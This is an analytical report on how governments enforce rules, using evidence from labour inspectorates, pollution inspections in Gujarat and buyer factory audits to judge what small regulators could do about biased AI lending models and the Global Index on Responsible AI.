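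Individual employers differ widely from the average. Inspectors respond to complaints and also choose targets themselves, and Lira and colleagues cite evidence that an establishment's size, staff turnover and distance from the nearest enforcement office strongly predict whether it gets a visit. More than a third of inspected establishments receive a citation, but inspectors look where they expect to find violations, so this share can't be applied to all Brazilian employers.

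The 5 percent also leaves out informal businesses. Worldwide, 57.8 percent of workers were in informal employment in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*. In sub-Saharan Africa the share was nearly nine in ten, at 91.4 percent among women and 86 percent among men. The global share has barely moved since 2015, so a government that waits for its economy to become formal before planning how to enforce AI rules could wait a very long time.

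### Why the ILO rejected its own ratio

The ILO no longer recommends judging an inspectorate by the number of workers per inspector. Its *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) state that a ratio based only on workers "should not be used as a benchmark". A government should also consider the inspectors' functions, the number, size and situation of workplaces, the complexity of the law, the available money and equipment, and the practical conditions of a visit.

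Two hypothetical countries each have a million workers and 25 inspectors, so both meet the benchmark of one inspector per 40,000 workers. Each inspector makes 100 visits a year. In the first country, everyone works in one of 1,000 large factories, and the inspectors can visit each factory more than twice a year. In the second, people work in 200,000 shops and workshops, and visiting them all would take 80 years. AI deployments are more like the shops, at least where each lender or clinic sets up its own system.

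Real inspectorates differ just as much in how active they are. Armenia has had about 1.1 inspectors per 10,000 workers, enough to meet the benchmark for rich countries, which Austria and Belgium both miss. But each Armenian inspector made only about five visits in 2010, according to DBnomics' *Labour inspection visits per inspector*. In Argentina the figure was 359 in 2022. Argentina has never had more than 0.41 inspectors per 10,000 workers in the ILO series, but even at its lowest recorded ratio, 0.18, 359 visits per inspector would mean about 65 visits per 10,000 workers, compared with fewer than six in Armenia. Some of the gap may come from what each country counts as a visit, as a five-minute check of a shop's payroll and a two-day examination of a chemical plant both count as one.

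Inspectors also need transport, training and legal powers. The US Department of Labor lists shortages of vehicles and fuel, poor training and a lack of authority to enter the workplaces most likely to employ children. It counted 76 of the 131 countries and territories as having a digital system for tracking inspections in 2024 (*2024 Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor*, US Department of Labor, 2025). Without such a system, an inspectorate may not know which employers it has already warned.

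The ratio is a poor way to rank countries, as the ILO says, but it can still show when enforcement is impossible. If Uganda's 21 inspectors each made 100 visits a year, they would make 2,100 in total. Better targeting would improve the choice of workplaces, but nearly all would still go unvisited.

### How the Global Index on Responsible AI works

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of AI governance, scoring 135 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 100. Local researchers answered up to 382 questions about each country, using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. They found 376 government "frameworks", which include both binding laws and non-binding strategies, and 828 government initiatives, such as training programmes and working groups.

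The index has five equally weighted subject areas: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. In each area, a country gets a mark for its AI policy, a mark for the work of civil society groups, and a mark for "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, which the team took from other datasets. A country loses points if researchers documented its government using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance or social scoring. The formula is

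*score = (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty.*

The penalty multiplier is 1 for a country with no documented category of misuse, 0.96 for one category, and 0.90 for four or more. The multipliers in the table are calculated from the published marks and scores.

| Country | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
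| Kenya | 38.2 | 23.2 | 53.1 | 0.96 | 39.5 |
| Ghana | 36.3 | 14.0 | 56.2 | 0.96 | 38.4 |
| Rwanda | 28.5 | 6.0 | 52.9 | 1 | 33.6 |
| South Africa | 10.8 | 43.7 | 62.7 | 1 | 29.7 |
| Bangladesh | 12.9 | 5.9 | 40.2 | 0.96 | 19.6 |
| Uganda | 5.6 | 4.2 | 46.4 | 0.96 | 17.0 |

Of Uganda's 17.7 points before the penalty, 13.9 come from enabling conditions, which have nothing to do with AI. Kosovo gets zero for AI policy and still scores 18.6, ahead of Uganda. A reader therefore can't tell from the total whether a country has done anything about AI. Including general conditions still makes sense, because an AI law has little effect where courts don't work.

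### What the index found

The average score is about 35. Norway scores highest, at 75.3, and South Sudan lowest, at 4.0. The Global North, which the index defines as the countries on the UN's list of developed economies, averages 55, and the Global South averages 27.

Adams and colleagues also checked whether governments had acted on their frameworks. They counted each topic in a country's framework, such as human oversight or children's rights, as a separate case. They found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South.

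These percentages are weak evidence of enforcement, because a single government activity on a topic counts as implementation. A ministry that held a workshop on fair algorithms would count as having implemented its fairness policy, even if no official had examined an algorithm. The most common activities were training courses and workshops, which the researchers found in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies, 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation.

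The gap in legal force is wider. Binding instruments covered 22 percent of cases in the Global South and 58 percent in the Global North. Schwab and colleagues also found 22 percent in their mapping, but they counted individual provisions and included rich jurisdictions, so the match is partly a coincidence.

Much of the Global North's lead comes from the EU AI Act. Between the index's first edition, published in 2024, and its second, researchers recorded 76 gains in binding coverage, 67 of them in the Global North. The Act accounts for 51 of these gains, because the researchers credited it to each of the 21 member states in the sample. The topics they credited include human oversight and impact assessment, although the Act's high-risk duties on credit scoring will not apply until December 2027. The index therefore probably overstates both the protection Europeans have now and the current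 gap between North and South.

A second index, the AGILE Index 2025, covers AI governance in 40 countries and shows a similar pattern. Middle-income countries trail high-income ones by more than 40 percentage points on its measure of the capacity to implement regulation, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026). The comparison leaves out low-income countries, where the gap is likely to be wider. The composite score also depends on which indicators the index's designers chose and how they weighted them, so a 40-point gap does not mean that middle-income regulators catch 40 percent fewer violations.

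### Offices that have not opened

In an April 2026 opinion article, Chowdhury and Das, former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, described several governments that had announced AI regulators without setting them up. Some of these offices may have opened since.

Rwanda approved a national AI policy in April 2023 and estimated that it would cost $76.5 million over five years. By the end of that year it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of the total. It may have raised more since then, but three years after the policy was approved, Rwanda's Responsible AI Office had still not opened. The government had made more progress on basic infrastructure, with the share of Rwandans using the internet rising from 26 percent in 2020 to 62 percent in 2024.

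Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, and the cabinet approved it in February 2026. The strategy promised a Responsible AI Office, which did not exist in April 2026. Yet Ghana's score of 38.4 is above the world average.

Bangladesh's plans are more ambitious. Its AI policy of early 2026 proposes seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the new bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning. The policy came out after the Global Index stopped collecting evidence, so it could raise Bangladesh's score considerably in the next edition, even if none of the seven bodies has hired an inspector by then.

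South Africa, by contrast, has the most labour inspectors per worker of the three countries that Lira and colleagues compare, and the best enabling conditions of the six in the table above, but its AI policy mark is only 10.8. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the replacement for the draft AI policy the country withdrew in April 2026 has been delayed to March 2027. The title quotes Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, on how the first draft collapsed. Rwanda scores higher than South Africa overall, but the index can't show which country would give a person refused a loan because of a faulty model a better chance of redress. It might well be South Africa, where general institutions are stronger.

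Rich countries also face delays. EU member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, but Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of the 27 had formally done so. The European Commission's AI Office has about 140 staff. Most member states missed the deadline even though they could draw on existing product-safety and data protection authorities. A country that has to create such authorities from nothing would probably take longer.

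Chowdhury and Das conclude that poorer countries should fund one regulator properly and start with two or three sectors. The inspector figures support this conclusion. A dozen officials could closely monitor a few dozen lenders, but if they were split among seven new bodies, each body would have fewer than two on average.

### How many officials AI rules would need

Where no AI regulator exists, the data protection authority often does the work, as in Kenya and Uganda. Kenya's authority oversees more than one million enterprises. To match Brazil's labour inspectors, who visit 5 percent of establishments a year, it would have to visit at least 50,000 annually. Each Brazilian inspector visits at most about 100 establishments a year, so the Kenyan authority would need at least 500 inspectors working at the same pace. Examining a scoring model will also take longer than checking a payroll.

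Pay would be a problem even if the government approved the posts, because people who can test a machine-learning model can usually earn more at a bank or a technology company than in the civil service. In 2006 the ILO noted that many successful labour inspectors had likewise left for better-paid private jobs. A middle-income state can avoid this, as Brazil has. Its labour inspectors have secure jobs and salaries in the top 5 percent of the national income distribution, which may help explain why the service functions despite its small size.

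Visiting all of Kenya's million enterprises would be wasteful, however, because most probably hold little more than customer lists and staff records. The regulator could investigate those only after a complaint and concentrate on the few hundred organisations that use software to decide about loans, jobs or medical care, though it would first have to identify them.

### Counting AI systems

To calculate its inspection coverage, an agency must know how many employers or systems there are to inspect. Labour ministries know the number of registered employers and can estimate informal work from household surveys. AI regulators usually have no such total. Even for governments' own algorithmic systems, only 18 percent of the countries in the Global Index require public bodies to disclose which ones they use. In a foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme explains that AI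 usually enters a government through procurement, software updates and outside vendors' platforms rather than through one visible decision, so officials may not know how many systems their own ministry runs.

Better counts of systems and officials would still not measure conduct. The ILO's 2026 background paper on enforcement separates inputs (such as the number of inspectors) and outputs (such as visits and sanctions) from impact, meaning a change in employers' behaviour, including employers no inspector has visited. The ILO admits that impact is hard to measure, because behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to inspection. Inspector ratios measure inputs, and Brazil's 5 percent is an output. The Global Index measures documents and government activity, and Adams and colleagues state that they do not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of companies.

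Uganda's score of 17.0 would rise if parliament passed a detailed AI law, even if nobody enforced the law and the Kampala lender kept refusing loans to women who share a phone. The score would not change if the lender corrected its model and began lending to them.

Records of misconduct can mislead in the opposite direction. The index lists 35 countries with credible evidence of unacceptable government uses of AI, including Canada, Germany and the Netherlands but not Rwanda or Turkmenistan. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may suffer from "detection bias", because journalists and campaigners there can discover and publish what the government does. A clean record may mean that a government behaves well or that nobody can investigate it. Complaints and fines are also ambiguous, because a regulator that starts doing its job will usually record more violations even while conduct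 improves.

An official would have to test a sample of decisions to measure conduct. Uganda already has a regulator that licenses digital lenders, and it could ask each licence holder whether software scores its applicants. Each year it could pick a few lenders at random from those that say yes and have a specialist rerun several hundred old applications, comparing the refusal rates of men and women with similar repayment records. A random sample of 20 lenders would reveal more about how Ugandan borrowers fare than visits to the 20 with the most complaints, because applicants seldom know that a model's decision was unfair.

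## Studies of what state inspections change

Economists have studied whether employers in Mexico, Brazil and Peru behave differently after inspections, which counts of inspectors and visits cannot show. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a pollution regulator let researchers assign some of its inspections at random. The Latin American studies disagree even about whether inspections raise or lower employment, probably because they cover different firms and offences.

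### Random inspections in Mexico

Mexico's labour ministry draws its routine inspections at random, so the firms it visits should resemble those it doesn't. *Increasing the Cost of Informal Employment* (Samaniego de la Parra and Fernández Bujanda, 2024) uses more than 480,000 random inspections to study formal firms, where some staff work off the books. It combines administrative records with household surveys to follow the workers.

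After an inspection, informal workers were temporarily more likely to get a formal job at the same firm, but also more likely to leave or lose their job. Formal workers were temporarily more likely to keep their jobs there, and their monthly wages rose for a while. The lasting effect was a fall in the firms' formal employment. An inspection makes off-the-books labour more expensive, and firms seem to have responded by registering some workers and employing fewer people.

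Errors and gaps in a list of workplaces weaken any random draw from it. Christine Murray, a journalist at the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that the ministry draws from a national directory that contains defunct businesses and bad data and omits the informal sector. Under President Enrique Peña Nieto, more than a third of over 700,000 recorded inspections were "commission reports", which inspectors file when faulty documents have kept them from entering the workplace. If the 480,000 inspections include such reports, the study understates the effect of inspections in which the inspector enters the workplace.

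### Brazil's 7.8 percent fall in employment

Lira and colleagues compared the change in employment at each inspected establishment with the change over the same period at establishments inspected later. They relied on the timing of inspections because employers don't know when an inspector will come. They could not treat the choice of firms as random because Brazilian inspectors often respond to complaints.

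The data run from 2007 to 2017. The paper gives the number of inspections as about 1.3 million in one place and 2.6 million in another; the smaller figure matches the number of establishments inspected at least once. The main estimates use only 50,639 formal establishments, each with 10 to 499 employees, a single inspection, and employees on record in all eleven years.

Within three years of an inspection, employment was an estimated 7.8 percent lower than it would have been without one. Hiring fell by 9.5 percent and separations (workers quitting or losing their jobs) by 5.3 percent, so the establishments shrank because they hired fewer people. Employment also fell by 7.2 percent at the three-quarters of establishments that had received no notice of a violation. Lira and colleagues attribute this mainly to deterrence, because a firm that has had one visit expects another. They also mention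 corruption as an unverified possibility, since a bribe could cost a firm as much as a fine, or more. Official fines averaged less than $500 per inspected establishment.

The workers fared better than the establishments. Lira and colleagues matched 37,250 workers at establishments inspected in 2011 with similar workers whose employers were not inspected. The inspected establishments' workers became about 1 percent more likely to have a formal job in the next half-year, but their chances returned to normal within three years. Wages grew more slowly for those who stayed, while those who left earned slightly more, mostly because they moved to better-paying employers.

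The sample leaves out establishments that closed and the 538,735 that inspectors visited more than once, which probably include many of the worst offenders. It also covers only formal contracts, so some of the missing hires may have worked off the books. Complaints might follow problems that would have shrunk the business anyway, although employment at inspected and not-yet-inspected establishments had moved in parallel before the inspections. A fall in employment also doesn't show whether the employer began to obey the law.

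### Peru's new inspectorate

Peru created a national labour inspection agency in 2013 and extended it across the country in stages. Formal firms then faced more frequent and larger fines. In *Does the Enforcement of Labor Regulations Reduce Informality?*, Pinto, Valdivia Rivera and Winkler (2026) examined the years 2010 to 2019 and found no significant change in total employment, in informal jobs within formal firms, or in the share of people working for informal firms.

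In the earlier Peruvian trial, by contrast, letters about fines led very large firms to register more workers. Both results can be true because most of Peru's informal workers are outside such firms, so an improvement at a few hundred big employers might not show up in figures for the whole labour market. The study of heavier fines on formal firms is therefore good evidence that the fines did little to shrink informal work, but weaker evidence about how the fined firms behaved.

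### Mexico's large manufacturers

*Violation and Enforcement of Workplace Regulations* (Colonna, Pérez Pérez and Rodrian, 2025) also used Mexico's random inspections, but covered only large manufacturers and rules on safety, health and training. It compared firms after their first inspection with firms in the same random draw that had not yet had one. Inspected firms spent more on training and were less likely to be found breaking the rules at later random inspections, which is the most direct evidence of better compliance in the four labour studies. Accidents also fell in the industries and municipalities where inspections took place.

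Employment at inspected firms rose by 4 to 7 percent within a year, mainly at firms where inspectors had found violations. Colonna and colleagues attribute this to employers' power over workers. A large factory with few rivals for labour can offer dangerous conditions and still fill most of its posts. When an inspector forces it to make the work safer, more people are willing to work there, and it grows. Employment rose more where a few employers dominated the local labour market, as this explanation predicts. But most of the new staff came from other formal firms, so the country gained fewer jobs than the inspected firms did.

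### Why the results differ

| Study | Firms | What inspectors mainly checked or punished | Formal employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaniego de la Parra and Fernández Bujanda | Mexican formal firms in all sectors | General labour conditions, including off-the-books work | Lasting fall |
| Lira and colleagues | Brazilian establishments with 10 to 499 staff | Many rules, most often unpaid social contributions | Down 7.8% within three years |
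| Pinto and colleagues | Peru's whole labour market | Breaches by formal firms | No measurable change |
| Colonna and colleagues | Large Mexican manufacturers | Safety, health and training | Up 4–7% within a year |

Colonna and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two Mexican studies to differences in the firms sampled. Their firms are about twice as large on average as those in the other study, and fewer than 5 percent of the manufacturing workers in their sample are informal. Inspecting such a firm has little effect on the price of informal labour because the firm uses hardly any. A small workshop that has to start paying social security for half its staff faces a higher cost for every worker it keeps.

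The type of offence explains part of the contrast with Brazil. Unpaid social contributions accounted for 31 percent of Brazilian citations in 2017, and having to pay them makes labour more expensive. But Brazilian establishments cited only for health and safety also shrank, by about 15 percent, the opposite of what happened in Mexico's factories. That estimate covers only 363 establishments and is very imprecise. Brazilian inspectors can also stop work at a dangerous site, which reduces employment directly. Firm size and the remedy inspectors choose therefore seem to matter as much as the rule.

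A lender might react to an AI inspection as the Brazilian establishments did. The Kampala lender could make fewer loans to the people whose scores are in dispute instead of correcting its scoring model. If it did so by no longer advertising to poorer women, an official who only compared refusal rates for men and women would miss the change, so the official would also need to track the number of loans.

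### The Gujarat experiment

None of the labour studies separates the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing better targets. An experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board came closer to separating them. India sets strict limits on industrial pollution, and the board can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. But it lacked the staff to visit plants as often as its rules required.

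Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, selected 960 small and medium-sized plants in highly polluting industries. Half of them received extra inspections from mid-2009 to mid-2011. Each of these plants was due one visit at the start of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. The board formed new teams, each pairing a retired scientist with a serving engineer, and gave them a random list of plants each morning. The teams' reports went to the same laboratories and officials as any others, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the experiment.

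Plants in the treatment group had 3.24 inspections a year, compared with 1.40 in the comparison group, and their managers noticed the increase. The board issued more than twice as many citations to treatment plants as to comparison plants. It did not order significantly more closures, and the treatment plants did not install more pollution-control equipment.

Independent teams, mostly from university engineering departments, then measured pollution at the plants. The board had promised not to use their results for enforcement, so managers had less reason to hide anything. In the comparison group, 61 percent of readings were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised that share by 3.6 percentage points, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.087). Average pollution did not fall significantly. The improvement came from plants just above the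 limit, which could comply with a small change.

The board's own readings help explain the weak result. In the first year, the extra inspections roughly doubled the number of plants it caught above the legal limit. But it found about as many plants with readings more than five times the limit in the treatment group (35) as in the comparison group (33). The board reserved its harshest penalties mainly for such plants, and it already knew about nearly all of those that an inspection was likely to catch. In the comparison group, 44 percent of plants had less than one visit a year, while some had nine. The random visits therefore went largely to plants that were unlikely to face severe penalties even after a bad report.

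### How the model isolates targeting

The experiment changed two things at once, since the extra inspections were both more numerous and random. No group received extra inspections of the board's own choosing. To estimate what those would have achieved, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in the published version of the paper, built a mathematical model of the board and the plants. It works roughly as follows:

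1. Each plant decides whether to run its pollution-control equipment. Running it costs money and reduces pollution by a certain proportion.
2. The board sees some signs of how dirty each plant is, but not its true pollution. It has a fixed number of inspections and distributes them to reduce pollution as much as possible.
3. The plant estimates how many inspections it will get. It runs the equipment if *cost of running it < expected inspections × fall in expected penalty per inspection*.
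4. After an inspection, the board can drop the case, warn the plant, inspect again or close it. The plant can ignore the board or install new equipment, at an average cost of $17,000. Plants' choices at this stage reveal how much they fear closure.
5. The researchers fit the model to the board's records and the experiment's results. They then simulate what would happen with the same number of inspections but a different way of choosing plants.

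The condition in step 3 is a version of the deterrence condition, and a hypothetical example shows why targeting matters. Suppose pollution control equipment costs $2,000 a year to run. If running it cuts a very dirty plant's expected penalty by $1,500 per inspection, two inspections a year are enough to make running it worthwhile. A plant slightly over the limit might save only $200 per inspection, so it would need more than ten inspections a year.

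In the simulations, inspections the board chose itself reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that plants predict the board's behaviour correctly. The 2014 version used a different model and measured costs to plants instead of pollution, but its results were consistent with this. The average inspection led to $2,650 in penalties and equipment costs in the comparison group and $1,340 in the treatment group.

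The board's targeting worked even though its information was poor. Estimates in the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) imply that the board observed less than 2 percent of the variation in pollution that the model's other variables cannot explain. Yet in the year after the independent survey, officials made more visits to comparison plants that the survey had found to be dirty, although they had never seen its readings. They had information that was missing from their own laboratory results, perhaps from complaints, local reputation or what they could see from the road. Better monitoring would let them do more, and the 2018 simulations suggest that it would reduce emissions.

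### The case for discretion and the risk of bribes

Officials can have discretion over which firms to visit and over what to do when they find a violation. The Gujarat results support giving them the first kind of discretion. Michael Piore and Andrew Schrank made the best-known argument for the second when they described a "Latin model" of labour inspection. In France, Spain and much of Latin America, one inspector covers most of the labour code and can decide whether to fine the employer, give advice or order a remedy. The United States divides the work among specialised agencies that rely more on penalties, and Hungarian inspectors must fine every employer they find in breach, according to Schrank.

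Inspectors who can choose how to respond to a violation can look for its cause. If workers work illegal overtime because an old machine keeps breaking down, helping the owner get a loan for a new one may do more than a fine. Roberto Pires, who studied inspectors in Brazil, argued that lasting compliance came from combining penalties with legal or technical help. This evidence is mostly case studies, though, and good inspectors may have chosen firms that were easier to help.

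The same freedom lets an inspector take bribes in exchange for leniency. Some countries try to prevent this by separating inspection from punishment. In the Dominican Republic only judges can impose sanctions, while Colombian inspectors can issue fines themselves. But judges can take bribes too, so Schrank puts more weight on how states recruit, pay and retain their officials. He cites research that finds secure tenure indispensable to honest and effective public service.

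The random visits in Gujarat also partly tested for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. If officials had been protecting the worst polluters by leaving them off their lists, the new teams making these visits should have found many of them. The teams found almost none that the board would have missed. But they worked for the same board and may have had the same weaknesses, and the test could not detect bribes paid after a visit.

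Even honest inspectors can grow too familiar with a business. In Florida, inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after adjusting for differences in strictness. *A Tale of Repetition* rules out capture and attributes the gap to closer attention on a first visit. Rotating inspectors would help with both capture and overfamiliarity, but a regulator with only two people who understand scoring models can't rotate them much.

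### Choosing inspections for a small AI regulator

A small AI regulator could inspect deployers at random, respond to complaints or concentrate on a few high-risk sectors. *Risk-based regulation for all* (2022) reports a consensus that inspecting at random and trying to inspect everyone are both poor options. The Gujarat results are consistent with this, but the board there had years of files and officials who knew the plants. A new AI regulator has neither, and its inspectors can't see bias in a model the way they could see smoke from a plant.

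Complaints alone can't fill this gap, since refused applicants seldom know that a model was at fault. Starting with one sector, such as licensed digital lenders, is more promising. The regulator already has their names and can use the same test on many of them. If it finds a fault in one lender's model, it can check the supplier's other customers for the same fault.

Within the sector, the best mix of targeted and random reviews depends on how good the regulator's warning signs are. Suppose 400 lenders use scoring software, 40 of them have a seriously biased model, and officials can review 30 lenders a year. A random review then has a 10 percent chance of finding bias. The table shows how many biased models officials could expect to find in three scenarios, where 30 percent of the lenders they target have biased models, where their warning signs are useless, and where they avoid reviewing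 well-connected offenders.

| Yearly plan | Good warning signs | Useless warning signs | Offenders protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 random | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 targeted | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 targeted, 10 random | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The mixed plan produces two fewer findings when the warning signs are reliable, but it lets the regulator compare its targeted reviews with its random ones and learn whether its judgement is better than chance. One year's figures would be too small to show this, so the regulator would have to combine several years. Someone outside the inspection team should make the random draw, because an official protecting a lender could otherwise rig it too.

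Software could help inspectors choose targets. In October 2024, food-safety officials in Hangzhou, China, compared targets chosen by people with targets chosen using an AI model, sampling 100 batches for each method. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) reports that officials sampled 14 batches at wholesale markets, which the model had rated as fairly low-risk, and found no violations. But even if 5 percent of wholesale batches were unsafe, all 14 would pass about half the time. The model was also trained on almost three years of inspection records, which a new AI regulator would not have.

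Better targeting will achieve little if officials punish only the most flagrant cases. Plants in Gujarat at twice the legal limit had little reason to change, because the board mostly closed plants at five times the limit or more. Similarly, if a regulator suspended lenders only after a public scandal, a lender with a moderately biased score would have little reason to fix it. A small, reliable penalty for failing to correct a known fault would give the lender a reason to act.

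All of these studies concern workplaces, factories or food, and none measures the effects of inspecting AI systems. A regulator could measure them by improving on the Gujarat design. It would randomly divide its licensed lenders into three groups. Officials would choose which lenders to review in the first group, lenders in the second would be picked for review at random, and the third would get no extra reviews. At the end of the year, an independent team would test a sample of models from each group. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation*, a 2018 study, used a related design for market inspections. It assigned 83 of 106 market circuits to enforcement and varied how often and how predictably officials visited them.

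Even with 960 plants, Gujarat's trial could not firmly establish that doubling inspections improved compliance at all. A trial in a country with a few hundred digital lenders would detect only a large effect, unless the country pooled its results with neighbours that license similar companies.

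## What buyers' factory audits find and miss

Garment and electronics factories in poor countries, from Vietnam to Honduras, are often more likely to see a private auditor than a government inspector, according to research cited in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016). The evidence on what these buyer audits find is good because some auditing firms have given researchers access to tens of thousands of audit reports.

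### How an audit works

The buyer writes a code of conduct or adopts one from an industry body. The code usually bans child and forced labour and sets rules on pay, hours, safety and union rights. Suppliers must accept it to get orders. An auditing firm then visits the factory. It may announce the date, give the factory only a window of time, or arrive without warning.

Most factory audits last no more than a few days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022). Under SMETA, a widely used audit scheme, a visit takes one to five auditor days, depending on the size of the workforce (two auditors working for two days count as four). In that time, auditors walk through the building, check payrolls and time sheets, and interview workers, usually on the premises, where managers can see who talks to them. Only 10 percent of the 250 fashion brands in a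 2020 survey reported including off-site interviews in their audits.

Auditors list the violations they find, and many schemes also give the factory a score. A corrective action plan sets out what the factory should fix. Once the factory has dealt with the problems, some schemes issue a certificate valid for six months to three years. But an auditor can't force a factory to change. The buyer decides whether to press for repairs, help pay for them or take its orders elsewhere. Buyers and auditing firms rarely publish the reports, so workers usually can't correct them.

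Factories often pay for their own audits. At one large supplier to 70 brands, the factory paid for nearly half of the audits, and prices ranged from $645 to $3,700. The owner of an Asian auditing firm told Human Rights Watch that suppliers ask for someone "flexible" and hint at 50 or 100 more audits to come. In India, audited companies also pay for certification to SA8000, a labour standard created by a nonprofit, according to Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits, Not People* (2020).

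### Where suppliers comply more

In *Codes in Context*, Toffel, Short and Ouellet (2014) studied every audit that one large firm conducted from 2004 to 2009, except those in countries with very few. The data cover 21,836 establishments in 47 countries. The introduction gives the number of audits as 44,838, but the data section and tables give 44,383, so the higher figure is probably a slip.

The average audit recorded 6.38 violations. The table shows how this number changed when a country scored one standard deviation higher on each measure, with the other factors in the model held constant. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.)

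| Measure | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| Press freedom in the supplier's country | −1.71 |
| Public concern for environmental and consumer causes in the buyer's country | −0.99 |
| Legal protection of unions and strikes in the supplier's country | −0.41 |
| ILO conventions the supplier's country has ratified | −0.28 (p = 0.07) |
| International campaign groups per person in the supplier's country | −0.21 (not significant) |

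Press freedom mattered most, probably because a factory owner has more to fear where local journalists can report abuses. Workers in such countries may also speak more openly to auditors, which would raise the number of recorded violations. Auditors still recorded fewer violations there, so the true difference in conditions could be larger than the table shows. However, 64 percent of the audits took place in China, where the press has little freedom. The result therefore depends heavily on how China compares with other countries, and it differs from them in many ways that the model may not capture.

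The evidence on ILO treaties is weak because the result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Governments might also ratify only the conventions that their employers already follow. Less than a tenth of the variation in violations was between countries, so a factory's location is a poor predictor of how it treats its workers. Still, suppliers complied best where laws and the press were already strong, which is some evidence against the idea that buyer audits can replace local institutions.

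### Who pays and who visits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) looked at the auditors themselves. It used 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, from the same years and probably the same firm. Each factory had at least two audits, so the study could compare results for the same factory under different auditors. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so the strictest ones are unlikely to have been sent to the worst factories.

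| Feature of the audit | Change in recorded violations (average 6.5) |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | +0.14 |
| The team was all women instead of all men | +0.35 |
| The team was mixed instead of all men | almost +0.5 |
| The visit was unannounced | +0.2 (not significant) |

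The effect of payment may be larger than 0.6. In the 47-country study, audits paid for by buyers recorded about two more violations than audits paid for by factories. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the factories, because the study did not compare each factory with itself. But audits paid for by agents and other middlemen had similar results to those paid for by buyers, so Short and colleagues could have hidden part of the effect by grouping agents with factories. Trials that changed who pays auditors give firmer evidence.

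The result for unannounced visits is surprising because auditors told Human Rights Watch that advance notice makes deception easier. A factory that keeps a second set of payroll records all year may not need advance notice to deceive auditors, or the data may be too noisy to show a small effect.

Auditors recorded fewer violations when they returned to a factory they had audited before, as restaurant inspectors in Florida did on repeat visits. Courses on subjects such as payroll manipulation made a significant difference to the number of violations that audit teams recorded, but graduate degrees did not.

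### Violations nobody records

An audit report counts only what auditors notice and choose to write down:

*recorded violations = actual violations × share that auditors notice and report.*

Suppose factories average 13 violations each and auditors record half of them, or 6.5. If the next round of audits records 5.9, the factories may have improved to 11.8 violations, or they may still have 13 while the auditors record only 45 percent. Researchers can distinguish these explanations, as Short and colleagues tried to do, when they know that only the auditor or the payer changed. Even then, they can't learn from the reports whether the true number is 13 or 30.

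The same doubt applies to repeat audits. On average, a factory's fourth audit recorded 2.8 fewer violations than its first. Its managers may have fixed the problems, or they may have learned what auditors look for.

Some suppliers hire consultants to help them pass audits by forging pay records, coaching workers on what to say and having blocked exits cleared for the day of the visit. An auditor in Myanmar and Thailand told Human Rights Watch that workers there would say they never worked overtime, so he had to check indirectly by asking whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday.

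A Cornell University team examined 40,458 audits over seven years and judged about 45 percent unreliable, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. More than half of the 31,652 audits in China and India relied on false or unreliable information, so the rate in the other 11 countries must have been below 30 percent. The unreliable audits reported shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws, so a buyer who trusted them would have rewarded the wrong factories.

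Honest auditors also miss what workers are afraid to say. ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, surveyed Indian workers through a mobile app, and 28 percent reported sexual harassment. Only 0.8 percent of its audits in India found inhumane treatment of any kind, including harassment. Because an audit covers a whole factory, the share of audits with a finding should have been higher than the share of workers affected if auditors had found what workers reported. The workers who answered may not have been typical, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

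Other findings are cut from the report after the visit. An auditor in Myanmar submitted a report with more than 20 findings, and her supervisor returned it with nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. The brand was paying for the audit, so making the buyer pay does not remove every reason to be lenient.

### How little improvement lasts

In *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, Sarosh Kuruvilla, who led the Cornell research, assembles some of the best evidence on whether audits improve conditions over time. The studies reviewed there show factories moving in and out of compliance, with no improvement in rights to unionise and bargain. One factory that supplied the shoe company New Balance had 13 assessments in three years, with scores from 5 to 87 out of 100. Either conditions there changed drastically between visits or the scores measured them poorly.

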